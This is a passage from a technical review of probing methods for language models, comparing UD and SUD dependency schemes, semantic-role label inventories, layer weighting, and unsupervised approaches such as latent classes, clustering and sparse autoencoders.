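| Italian | 14 | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD |
| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 | 3.37 | Neither |
| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 | 4.22 | Neither |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 | 4.07 | Neither |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |

Adpositions are prepositions and postpositions, which do the same job but follow the noun, as in Japanese. Results for languages that use many adpositions mostly favor UD. Chinese is the exception, with few adpositions but much taller trees in SUD. Korean has few separate function words partly because its treebank often counts them as part of the neighboring content word.

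The amount of training data does not explain the difference. The treebanks ranged from 3,664 sentences in Turkish to 48,814 in Russian, so Kulmizev and colleagues cut them all to 3,664 and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell a little in some of the larger treebanks, but the gap between UD and SUD hardly changed.

A gap of a few points is small given how often the two schemes disagree. In Russian, the BERT probes scored 71 for UD and 69 for SUD. Adpositions make up 10% of the words in the Russian treebank, and switching schemes normally changes the parent of both the adposition and its noun. A probe that still produced UD trees after training on SUD labels would lose far more than two points. So the SUD probe must have found much of what is specific to SUD, and the activations support both trees almost equally well. Of the three readings of a probe's success given earlier, this looks most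 like selection, in which the labels determine which of several structures available in the activations the probe recovers.

The accuracy for different kinds of words gives some support to the idea that BERT and ELMo link content words directly. UD probes were more accurate than SUD probes on nearly every kind, with the largest differences for function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries. The comparison is unfair for prepositions, because a UD probe only has to attach "from" to the noun that follows, while a SUD probe has to work out what the whole phrase modifies. The reverse is true for nouns, because a UD probe has to attach "room" to "chased", while a SUD probe only has to attach it to "from". One would therefore expect SUD probes to do better on nouns, but UD probes were more accurate there too.

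### Are SUD trees simply harder to predict?

This gap may arise because the models' activations resemble UD trees more closely than SUD trees, because the structural probe handles flat trees better than tall ones, or because SUD trees are harder to predict by any method.

To check whether SUD is harder in general, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full dependency parsers on the same treebanks, starting from BERT and adjusting its weights during training. The parsers averaged 89.9 UAS for UD and 89.6 for SUD. When the name of each relation also had to be right, they averaged 86.5 for UD and 86.8 for SUD. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a parser that can change BERT's weights learns both schemes about equally well.

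*Comparing Learnability of Two Dependency Schemes* (Tuora, Przepiórkowski and Leczkowski, 2021) compared the schemes without using a language model's activations, by training five parsing systems on 21 treebanks in both UD and SUD. SUD scored higher in 146 of 210 comparisons. Of the 58 statistically significant differences, 46 favored SUD. The advantage came mostly from the three parsers that score possible links across the whole sentence, while the two that build the tree step by step favored neither scheme. Some of the advantage may come from SUD's smaller set of relation names, which makes the parsers' task easier. One English treebank has 36 basic relations in UD and 25 in SUD.

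For Italian, each of Tuora and colleagues' parsers differed by less than one UAS point between schemes on both treebanks they used, whereas Kulmizev's probes differed by ten or more. Tuora and colleagues also found that SUD's trees were deeper in all 21 treebanks, but that the difference in depth did not correlate significantly with the difference in parser scores, which suggests that deeper trees are not harder for parsers in general.

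Some schemes can still be easier to learn than others. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing*, Wisniewski and Lacroix (2017) changed how UD treebanks for 38 languages represented one construction at a time and retrained a parser. The parser's score differed by 0.66 UAS points on average. The largest difference, 8.1 points, came from changing how coordination ("me and you") was represented in Latin, a change that SUD does not make.

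Some of their other changes do match SUD. Making adpositions the parents of nouns lowered the score by 5.0 points in Galician, while making "is" the parent of "nice" in phrases such as "is nice" raised it by 2.9 in Slovenian. UD did better in 58.1% of all cases, and none of four measures of complexity predicted which scheme would do better more than 65% of the time. No network was probed here, yet effects of this size are as large as the average gap between the UD and SUD probes. A probe score can therefore differ by several points between two schemes for reasons unrelated to what a language model has learned.

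### The effect of tree height

Across the 13 languages, the UD advantage grew with the difference in height between the SUD and UD trees. The correlation was 0.82, so height would account for about two thirds of the variation between languages. The fit is not perfect. SUD makes Arabic trees 2.6 levels taller and Italian trees 2.1 levels taller, but Kulmizev and colleagues don't name Arabic among the languages with a clear UD advantage. The average number of words between a word and its parent also differs between the schemes, but it did not correlate significantly with the UD advantage.

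The correlation is only limited evidence of a bias in the probe, because it would also appear if BERT really did link content words directly and the probe had no trouble with tall trees. SUD trees are taller because they place function words between content words. In a language with few separate function words, the two schemes produce almost the same trees, so the differences in height and score must both be small. With only 13 languages, it is hard to distinguish the two explanations.

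Short sentences are a useful test because their trees cannot be very tall, but the schemes can still disagree about them. "Dogs have barked" has a height of 1 in both schemes, although the root is "barked" in UD and "have" in SUD. If BERT's activations were organized around the main verb, probes should be more accurate under UD even on sentences like this. But the probes were equally accurate under both schemes for sentences of up to ten words, and UD had an advantage only in longer ones. The SUD probes were slightly better at finding the root and the words directly below it. The equal scores are not conclusive, because many short sentences contain no function words that the schemes treat differently, but the result for roots is the opposite of what a general preference for UD predicts.

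*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) gives independent evidence that structural probes have trouble with depth. The researchers trained probes on UD labels for BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Accuracy fell as words got deeper in the tree, and at depth 10 the probes did about as well as an untrained baseline that used distances between the raw activations. Accuracy also fell when more words separated a parent from its dependent. To hold that separation fixed, the researchers generated sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are always next to each other however many clauses surround them, but the probes still did worse with more nesting.

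All of these trees follow UD, so a difference between schemes cannot be the cause. SUD puts more words at the depths where the probe struggles, and that alone would lower SUD's scores. The fault may still lie with the models rather than the probe. People also find triply nested sentences hard to follow, and a network may represent their structure only vaguely. In that case, the UD advantage would show that BERT represents deep structure poorly, but it would not mean that BERT sorts words by UD's rules.

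Whether the probe is linear or nonlinear matters as much as the choice of scheme. White and colleagues probed the final layer of multilingual BERT with a nonlinear version of the structural probe that has the same number of parameters as the linear one. The share of correct UD links rose in all six languages they tested, including by 2.6 points in Basque, 4.8 in English and 8.4 in Tamil. These gains are about as large as the gaps that Kulmizev and colleagues attribute to the models.

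The nonlinear probe also caps predicted distances, so its training favors accuracy on nearby words over long paths. If tall trees lower SUD's scores because the linear probe has to reproduce long paths, the gap between the schemes should shrink under the nonlinear probe. However, White and colleagues used only UD and acknowledge that another scheme might have given different results, citing a study of semantic roles.

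The comparison with full parsers also cannot show whether the gap comes from the model or the probe. Those parsers use a more powerful method than the structural probe to predict trees, and they also alter BERT's activations. A more informative test would train the same parser on fixed activations. If SUD then caught up with UD, the gap would come from the structural probe. If UD kept its ten-point lead in Italian, the case for a real difference in the activations would be much stronger, because parsers without BERT show almost no difference there.

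A linear structural probe recovers UD trees from BERT and ELMo somewhat more accurately than SUD trees, mostly in languages where SUD trees are much taller. The results for nouns suggest that some of this difference reflects direct links between content words in the activations. But the results for short sentences and roots suggest that tree height plays a large part, so the evidence so far does not establish a preference for UD.

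### Recent models

Results from BERT and ELMo, both released in 2018, may not carry over to current language models, which differ in size and in how they process text. BERT and ELMo use the words on both sides of each word, but most current models process text from left to right. In those models, the activation for "from" can reflect the earlier word "chased", its parent in SUD, but not the later word "room", its parent in UD. This could shift the probe's results toward SUD in languages with prepositions. However, the probe compares two activations at a time and might still recover the UD link from the activation for "room", which can reflect both "from" and "chased".

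No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison on recent models. Researchers still use structural probes, but they train them on UD alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues did this, as did *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026), which probed 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters for structure that UD does not mark. The closest recent work with SUD labels is *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of treebanks for African languages. In one of its tests, language models receive a sentence split into words and must write out each word's parent and relation. This measures whether a model can produce a SUD tree on request, which it might do by applying rules it has read about, regardless of which kind of tree its activations resemble.

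## The same sentences probed under three inventories of semantic roles

Kulmizev and colleagues compared how accurately probes predicted two kinds of grammatical tree. Switching labeling schemes can also change what researchers conclude about a network when accuracy stays almost the same. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed the same sentences with three sets of labels for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In English the three probes were about equally accurate, but they relied on different layers of the network. A study that used only one set of labels would have reported a single location for semantic roles.

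### Three ways to label who did what to whom

"John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John" have different subjects, but the giver, the receiver and the gift are the same in both. Linguists call these parts semantic roles. They disagree about how many roles to distinguish and how to group the verbs that share them. Kuznetsov (2021), in *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design*, compares how three schemes label "Mary bought a car":

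| Scheme | Group that "bought" belongs to | Mary | a car | Role labels in the English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | This sense of "buy" alone | Arg0 | Arg1 | 5 |
| VerbNet | A class that includes "order" and "hire" | Agent | Theme | 23 |
| FrameNet | The buying frame, with "purchase" | Buyer | Goods | 189 |

PropBank numbers each verb's roles and tries to keep the numbers consistent across similar verbs, so Arg0 is typically the participant who acts and Arg1 the one acted upon. VerbNet sorts verbs into classes by the grammatical patterns they share and gives them roles from a common list of about 30. FrameNet sorts words by the situation, or frame, they describe, and each frame has its own roles. Researchers still test language models against FrameNet, as *FrameBench* (2026) describes.

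Knowing whether a participant is the subject or the object is often enough to choose between Arg0 and Arg1. Choosing between FrameNet's Buyer and Communicator requires knowing the verb, because the subject of "bought" is a Buyer and the subject of "criticized" is a Communicator.

### Edge probing and layer weights

A semantic role relates a verb to one of its participants. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a method for such pairs. The probe receives only the activations of the two marked stretches of text, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and predicts the label that connects them, here Arg1. Because the probe cannot see the rest of the sentence, any information it uses from there must already be in those activations.

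To combine a word's activations from different layers, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave the probe a weighted sum:

combined activation = γ × (s₀h⁽⁰⁾ + s₁h⁽¹⁾ + … + s_L h⁽ᴸ⁾), where s_ℓ = e^(a_ℓ) / (e^(a₀) + … + e^(a_L))

Here h⁽ℓ⁾ is the word's activation at layer ℓ, and γ scales the whole sum. Training adjusts γ and the numbers a₀ to a_L together with the rest of the probe. The second formula, called softmax, turns a₀ to a_L into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, with three layers and values of 0, 0 and 1.1, the weights are about 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

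Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret a high weight as evidence that a layer contains more of the information the task needs. They summarize the weights by their average layer, or center of gravity:

center of gravity = 0×s₀ + 1×s₁ + … + L×s_L

In the example, this is 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. Applied to BERT, the method put parts of speech earliest, followed by grammatical relations, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language-processing software ran its steps in the same order. The study took its semantic roles from PropBank, which Kuznetsov and Gurevych describe as the role scheme most closely tied to syntax.

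Layer weights are indirect evidence of which layers hold information. If one layer's activations are ten times smaller than another's, the probe needs ten times the weight for the same contribution. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that activation sizes differ greatly between the layers of XLNet, a relative of BERT, and concluded that a high weight on its first layer could simply make up for small activations. Activation sizes vary much less across BERT's layers, though the paper warns that even small differences could affect the weights. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) adds that training data alone determine the weights, so the weights do not indicate which layers matter for new examples.

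Tenney, Das and Pavlick also used a second method, which avoids that last problem. They gave the probe one more layer at a time and measured how much its score on held-out text improved. In the 24-layer version of BERT, scores on many tasks improved most within the first seven layers, whereas the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The two methods put the tasks in the same general order but point to different layers, so the weights are better for comparing tasks than for finding the exact layer.

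### Similar accuracy from different layers

Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed multilingual BERT, the 12-layer model also used in the comparison of grammatical trees. They replaced the original edge probe's small neural network with a linear classifier. They also learned separate layer weights for the verb and the participant, which affected the results.

Their English labels came from SemLink, which maps PropBank's annotations to VerbNet and FrameNet. They kept a verb only if each of its roles had an unambiguous match in the other schemes, which left 23,900 labeled participants in 11,300 sentences. This kept the text identical for all three probes but removed the cases hardest to translate between schemes, where the probes might have differed more.

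The PropBank probe was 96% accurate, the VerbNet probe 94% and the FrameNet probe 92%. On a version of the model with random weights, the same probes reached 67%, 47% and 18%. The trained network therefore added 29, 47 and 74 percentage points, a wide range given how similar the final scores were. A PropBank probe can do fairly well without the trained network because it has only five labels to choose from.

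The centers of gravity below show which layers the probes relied on. The first two rows are simpler tasks included for comparison.

| What the probe predicts | Whose activation | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | The word | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| Grammatical relation | The parent word | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| PropBank role | The verb | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| VerbNet role | The verb | 4.28 | 5.24 |
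| FrameNet role | The verb | 4.36 | 5.13 |
| PropBank role | The participant | 6.11 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet role | The participant | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet role | The participant | 6.16 | 5.75 |

In English, the scheme made almost no difference for participants but moved the average layer for verbs by more than one layer. For verbs, the PropBank probe drew on about the same layers as the probe for grammatical relations, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes drew on earlier layers, where word identity is easier to find. An average near the middle of the network could also come from equal weights on every layer, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych also compared the full sets of weights and found the same division.

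A researcher with only the PropBank labels would have concluded that BERT handles semantic roles alongside or after syntax, as the 2019 study did. Another researcher, using the same method with FrameNet labels, would have placed the verb's contribution before syntax. Neither would have had reason to doubt the result, since both probes were more than 90% accurate.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych argue that the VerbNet probe also draws on later layers associated with syntax, which would suit a scheme that classifies verbs by their grammatical patterns. But the VerbNet probe's center of gravity is slightly earlier than the FrameNet probe's, so the averages do not neatly order the three schemes from grammar to meaning.

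These layer numbers may not apply to other networks. Fayyaz and colleagues probed each layer separately and found that linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. The choice of text seems to matter less. Kuznetsov later trained probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations on four English treebanks and found similar weights in all of them.

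### The German PropBank labels

The PropBank result was different in German, where the probe read the verb from nearly the same layers as the VerbNet and FrameNet probes did. These layers were close to those for word identity and well before those for grammatical relations. The other tasks showed broadly similar patterns in both languages, though German generally relied on later layers. Kuznetsov and Gurevych therefore doubt that German word order or case endings explain the PropBank difference, and point to how the labels were made.

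The English sentences were annotated directly with PropBank labels, while the German labels began as FrameNet-style annotations in a corpus called SALSA. For a 2009 parsing competition, researchers converted the German annotations semi-automatically into PropBank's numbered roles, using one rule per frame. Others later added VerbNet labels.

In Kuznetsov's examples, the German verbs for "welcomed", "criticized" and "regretted" all belonged to a frame for expressing judgments. The conversion rule for that frame labeled the speaker Arg0 and the thing judged Arg3. "Defended" belonged to another frame, and its object became Arg1. The objects of "criticized" and "defended" have the same grammatical position but different numbers, so to predict the number, a probe needs information about the verb, or at least its frame, as well as the grammar. The PropBank-style labels therefore still contain FrameNet's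 grouping of verbs.

If this explanation is right, the probe detected a property of the labels that the name "PropBank" is too vague to convey. Kuznetsov and Gurevych recommend that researchers state both the scheme and the particular version of it they used. They present the explanation as an assumption and did not test it. The English sentences also have FrameNet labels, so researchers could test it directly by renumbering the English PropBank roles frame by frame, as in German, and checking whether the probe starts reading the verb from earlier layers.

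The German results may also reflect the small size of the data, which contain only 5,500 labeled participants. The probes were much less accurate, at 71% for PropBank, 73% for VerbNet and 59% for FrameNet, and weights that barely moved during training would look alike under any scheme. To test this, Kuznetsov retrained the English probes on smaller samples. The weights became more even, but their broad pattern appeared after 500 to 1,000 sentences, fewer than the German data contain. The German PropBank weights also differ clearly between verb and participant (5.18 and 6.12), so training did move them. Small data may have blurred the differences between the German schemes, but it does not easily explain why the PropBank probe's verb weights resemble those for word identity.

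### Whether the network has the roles

These results suggest that each scheme picks out different information that BERT contains. They could also mean that the scheme decides the finding, so that no one can say where BERT represents semantic roles without first specifying the roles. The first reading explains more. BERT's earlier layers contain information about the verb whether or not anyone trains a FrameNet probe, and the weights moved toward word identity when the role depends on the verb, as expected from the label definitions. The German exception follows the same pattern.

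But a linear edge probe could construct the roles from such information, because it adds one set of scores from the verb to another set from the participant. Suppose "bought" adds 2 points each to Buyer and Goods, "criticized" adds 2 each to Communicator and Evaluee (the thing judged), and being a subject adds 1 each to Buyer and Communicator. For "Mary" in "Mary bought a car", the totals are:

- Buyer: 2 + 1 = 3
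- Goods: 2 + 0 = 2
- Communicator: 0 + 1 = 1
- Evaluee: 0 + 0 = 0

The probe outputs Buyer, although the network supplied only the verb and the fact that Mary is the subject. One would expect such a probe to have these different weights for verbs and participants, but they would also fit a network that already represented the roles.

Results from the random-weight model are some evidence that the probe did more than memorize verbs one by one. Each word still has a recognizable activation in that model, and a probe could identify common English words from these activations with 92% accuracy. The FrameNet probe reached only 18% on the same model, so recognizing the verb was not enough. The comparison is uneven because the word-identification probe had about seven times as many examples. A stronger test would leave some verbs out of training. If a probe trained on "buy" but not "purchase" labeled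 the participants of "purchase" correctly, BERT's activations would have to group the two verbs in a way the probe could use.

Another scheme has no role names and instead rates each participant on eleven properties, such as whether it acted deliberately or was destroyed. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a separate probe for each property. The probes accounted for 83% of the variation in ratings of whether the participant was sentient and 75% for whether it acted deliberately, but only 22% for whether it was created and 11% for whether it was destroyed. Probes can therefore predict several properties of the Agent role from BERT's activations, even when the labels contain no such role.

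Most of the agent-like properties also tend to go with subjects in the annotated sentences, and their probes read the participant from layers similar to those used for grammatical relations, so they may partly be detecting subjects. Passive sentences can separate agents from subjects. In "Mary was given a book by John", Mary is the subject but John acts. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) similarly contrasts roles with syntax, but needs no role inventory. It tests whether the similarity between two sentences' activations follows their roles or their grammar, and compares the result with people's judgments of how similar the sentences are.

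## Letting categories emerge without fine-grained labels

Researchers trained the probes for grammatical trees and semantic roles on complete annotations, so they could only compare one human scheme with another. They can also withhold the detailed labels and see which groups form, which is the test of salience described earlier. But researchers still decide what to group, how many groups to allow and what to call them, and any of these decisions can reintroduce a human taxonomy.

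### Thirty-two hidden classes behind a yes-or-no task

Michael and colleagues call their method latent subclass learning. It keeps the edge-probing setup but puts 32 hidden classes behind a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity. The probe turns the phrase's activations into a feature vector x, and each class i has its own weights wᵢ, which give it a score sᵢ = wᵢ·x. The probe then combines all the scores into one probability:

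P(yes) = σ(log S) = S / (1 + S), where S = e^(s₁) + … + e^(s₃₂)

Suppose there are only three classes, with scores of 2, −1 and −3. Then S is 7.39 + 0.37 + 0.05 = 7.81, and the probability is 0.89. The phrase goes into the class with the highest score. If two classes swapped scores, the probability would stay the same, so the yes-or-no label doesn't indicate which class a phrase should go into.

A probe trained only to answer the question has little reason to use many classes. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms based on entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log 32 when all 32 classes are equally likely. Training minimizes this total:

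yes-or-no error + 1.5 × (log 32 − entropy of the average class probabilities) + 1.5 × (average entropy of each phrase's own class probabilities)

The middle term penalizes putting most phrases into a few classes, which keeps the classes varied. The last term penalizes spreading a phrase over several classes, which keeps them distinct. With only the variety term, the probe spread a typical entity almost evenly over all 32 classes, and with only the distinctness term, it put every entity into the same class. With both, it used the equivalent of seven equally large classes and confidently assigned most entities to a single class each.

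### What emerged

To compare the hidden classes with human labels, Michael and colleagues used a version of F1 designed for groups. For each phrase, precision is the share of its class that has the same human label, and recall is the share of phrases with that label that are in its class. They tuned the method on BERT-large with these results:

| Probe | F1, named entities | F1, UD relations |
|---|---|---|
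| Trained on the full human labels | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Hidden classes, both entropy terms | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hidden classes, no entropy terms | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Everything in one class | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The hidden classes scored about twice as high as a single class, but far below the supervised probe. Without the detailed labels, agreement for UD relations is less than half as high as for entity types. A researcher with only the supervised scores would have concluded that BERT represents the two about equally well.

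The averages hide large differences between categories. People formed a clear group in ELMo (F1 0.81), but in BERT they were mixed with places and nationalities (F1 0.48). Dates scored higher in BERT (0.70) than in ELMo (0.38). Events, laws and languages scored 0.03 or less in both models.

Some groups had no counterpart in the human scheme. The annotators separated cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"). In both networks, the hidden classes instead grouped numbers up to about seven with the ordinals, and placed larger numbers elsewhere.

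BERT's hidden classes divided semantic roles more finely than PropBank does. They were equivalent to about 19 equally large classes, compared with 9 for PropBank's labels. For Arg0, precision was 0.52 and recall 0.17, so Arg0 phrases were scattered over many classes in which about half the members were Arg0. That would fit a network that separates buyers from speakers, as FrameNet does, though Michael and colleagues didn't compare the classes with FrameNet. The variety term, which rewards splitting, can't fully explain the finer division, because with the same settings BERT's named-entity classes were slightly coarser than the human ones. The low recall also shows a weakness of F1, which penalizes even a sensible finer division.

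### How the human scheme gets back in

The yes-or-no task is built from the annotation it is supposed to avoid. Annotators decided which phrases were entities, so the hidden classes could only subdivide the phrases they had marked. A category that included some names and some ordinary nouns could not have appeared. For grammatical relations, the positive examples were pairs of words that UD links. SUD links many other pairs, and nobody has tested whether the same groups would emerge from those.

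Michael and colleagues also set the number of classes by hand, although they report similar results with more than 32. They chose the weights of the two entropy terms by how well the resulting classes agreed with the human labels. The agreement scores of 0.48 and 0.22 are therefore the best that the tuning could find, and other settings would have produced different classes. The tuning doesn't explain why people or dates form a group, however, because two weights contain too little information to specify a taxonomy.

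### Grouping the activations directly

Another way to withhold relation names is to train a probe for one property and look for a different one in the result. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained the structural probe described earlier on UD trees in 11 languages. For each linked pair of words they then subtracted one transformed activation from the other:

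v = B(h_parent − h_dependent)

Training pushes the length of v toward 1 for every linked pair and provides no information about its direction. If subjects point one way and objects another, relation labels cannot have caused the difference. Chi and colleagues plotted 100,000 of these vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The groups largely matched UD's relations, and the same relation from different languages usually fell into the same group.

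The mismatches are also informative. UD has one relation for adjectives that modify nouns, but the map separated adjectives before the noun from those after it. It divided determiners into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. It grouped the relative pronoun in "the man who is hungry" with the "that" of "I know that she saw me", though UD gives the two words different relations. Negatives such as "not" formed their own group. UD had a separate relation for them in its first version and dropped it in the second, so the agreement between network and scheme depends partly on the version of UD.

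This evidence is only visual. Chi and colleagues did not measure the agreement, and t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups. When they replaced t-SNE with principal component analysis, a simpler method that keeps the directions of greatest variation, they saw no clear pattern. A network with random weights produced much less coherent groups, which suggests that the pattern does not come from t-SNE alone. But the probe also contributed to the pattern. When they replaced the probe's matrix B with principal component analysis and then applied t-SNE, the major groups remained, but some of the others followed meaning or language instead of grammar.

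In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered BERT's activations instead of using a probe. They took final-layer activations for about 210,000 words in context from news articles and repeatedly merged the most similar ones until 1,000 clusters remained. Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters and found a meaning for 87.1%. Many were finer than the categories in any standard scheme. For example, decimals used as percentages and those used for money fell into separate clusters, though a part-of-speech tagger labels them identically.

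Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a human tag if at least 90% of its words had that tag. 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech. The figure rose to 50% when they merged the tags into nine broad ones, which they took as a sign that BERT has learned coarser categories. But merging tags could not have lowered the figure, since a cluster that is 90% singular nouns is also at least 90% nouns. The result also depends on the choice of 1,000 clusters, because more clusters means smaller ones, and small clusters are more likely to be uniform. Standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results, so they chose a number that avoided very large and very small clusters. They also left out function words to save memory, and these include most of the words that UD and SUD treat differently.

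Forcing every token into a cluster can give a false impression of order. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey et al., 2026) used a method that finds dense groups of tokens and leaves scattered ones out. Across layers of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, a median of 45% of tokens fell into any group, with about 65% in early layers and 40% in later ones. A language model classified each group as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear. It labeled 53.2% of the groups in Qwen3-8B syntactic and 39.8% semantic, while in Llama-3.1-8B each share was about 45%. Because the researchers chose these four options, the percentages cannot reveal a division unrelated to syntax or meaning.

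### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each activation in one group, but a word can be a noun, a place name and part of a quotation at once. A sparse autoencoder allows for this by describing each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *DECODE* (2026) puts the usual size at between 16,384 and 262,144 features. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation h from them:

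f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

In this formula σ is a function that never gives a negative result, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training uses no labels and minimizes the following:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the activity of the features)

The penalty can favor features that the network doesn't have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Suppose each has its own direction, and the directions are perpendicular and of length 1. A dictionary of six features, one for each color and shape, represents a blue square as 1 × blue + 1 × square. If the penalty is the sum of the activities, it is 2. A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination, and a "blue square" feature of length 1 needs an activity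 of only √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same activation. The larger dictionary therefore has the lower penalty, although the network has separate categories for color and shape and none for blue squares.

Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real models by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones trained on GPT-2. Some duplicated or combined features already there, but others improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionaries lacked. Because a small dictionary can be incomplete and a large one can contain unnecessary combinations, no size is clearly right, and they recommend choosing one to suit the task.

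Sparse autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, learn different features depending on their random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between runs for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different random initialization. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. When each activation could use 32 features, 62% were stable, compared with 50% when it could use 80.

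Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features cover much the same region of activation space in every run but divide it differently, so they need not be noise. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane but not the individual features. In such a region there may be no preferred set of categories for an unsupervised method to find, just as a color wheel has no natural boundary between blue and green. The less stable features also mattered less, since removing them did little harm to GPT-2's predictions.

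*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, learning to reconstruct activations cannot separate them without further assumptions. Aliasing can therefore occur even without labels, and more training data of the same kind would not fix it. In Jayabahu's ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer always coincide, so a sparse autoencoder would have no more basis than a probe for telling them apart.

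The autoencoder's design also builds in assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several designs on small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Words of the same part of speech clustered in the activations, but in all designs except one, some features were active together across different parts of speech.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose using human concepts to choose between dictionaries for image models. They prefer a dictionary if a few of its features can be combined to rebuild directions learned from human labels. This is sensible if the goal is features that people can use. But once human concepts have guided the choice, finding them in the dictionary is no longer independent evidence that the network has them.

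### Putting names to features

A sparse autoencoder represents each input as a list of numbers. *Position* (2025), which recommends the method for discovering unknown concepts, defines a feature as one of these numbers and a concept as a quality that the input may have. Researchers still have to match features to concepts. Dictionaries of features are too large to do this by hand, so researchers usually show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask what the texts have in common. They then score the answer, for example by testing whether it predicts where the feature is active.

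A language model used to name clusters has its own biases. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) asked ChatGPT to name clusters from BERT that people had already labeled. People gave 68.4% of the clusters names based on meaning and 16.7% names based on surface form, such as hyphenation. For ChatGPT, the figures were 85.5% and 1.1%. For example, it called a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". It also named 21 of the 26 clusters that people had judged meaningless, which may reflect wide knowledge or just a tendency to name anything. Human evaluators rated its names as equal to or better than the human ones for 75.5% of clusters, so most of its names were at least plausible. The comparison isn't quite fair to ChatGPT, which was given only lists of words, while the annotators had also seen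 the sentences. A different prompt could have asked it to consider grammar.

A feature's name can also be far too broad, even when it fits every example that suggested it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an existing tool had named "third-person singular verbs". New texts written to fit that name did not activate the feature, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Writing new texts is therefore a better test of a name than rereading the original examples.

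Scores for feature explanations are hard to interpret. A low score can mean that the feature is incoherent or that the explanation is bad, as *DECODE* notes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to procedural choices, such as which model writes the explanation and the word limit. A high score does not show that the model learned the feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the automatic explanations could still score well, although few of the features recurred across runs.

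### How far learned and human categories agree

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) clustered current language models' activations for everyday words and found that the clusters matched human categories better than chance, and more closely after the models had processed the words in context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders, but set the number of clusters to the number of human categories. This makes the comparison easy to score but leaves open whether the activations would otherwise divide into that many groups.

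Clusters formed without emotion labels apparently do not match human emotion categories closely. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, studied seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 36,308 Reddit comments, each labeled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They measured agreement between the clusters and the labels by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. With 28 clusters, the best layer of each model reached only 0.17 to 0.21. The clusters were most clearly separated when there were two, which largely divided positive from negative emotions.

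Linear probes on the same activations nevertheless predicted the 28 labels with an average F1 of 0.36 to 0.40, compared with about 0.02 for always answering "neutral". The activations contain information about the labels without forming separate clusters, so weak agreement between clusters and labels is poor evidence that a network lacks a distinction. The labels may also be partly responsible for the weak agreement. Fear and nervousness were among the most frequently merged pairs in every model, and human annotators often disagreed about nervousness.

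The agreement also depended on the prompt. It was 0.11 when Iyer and colleagues gave the smallest model only the comment, and 0.17 when they asked it to identify the emotion. Neither clustering used emotion labels, but the question itself introduced a human category. Some of the structure that seems to emerge may therefore result from the prompt.

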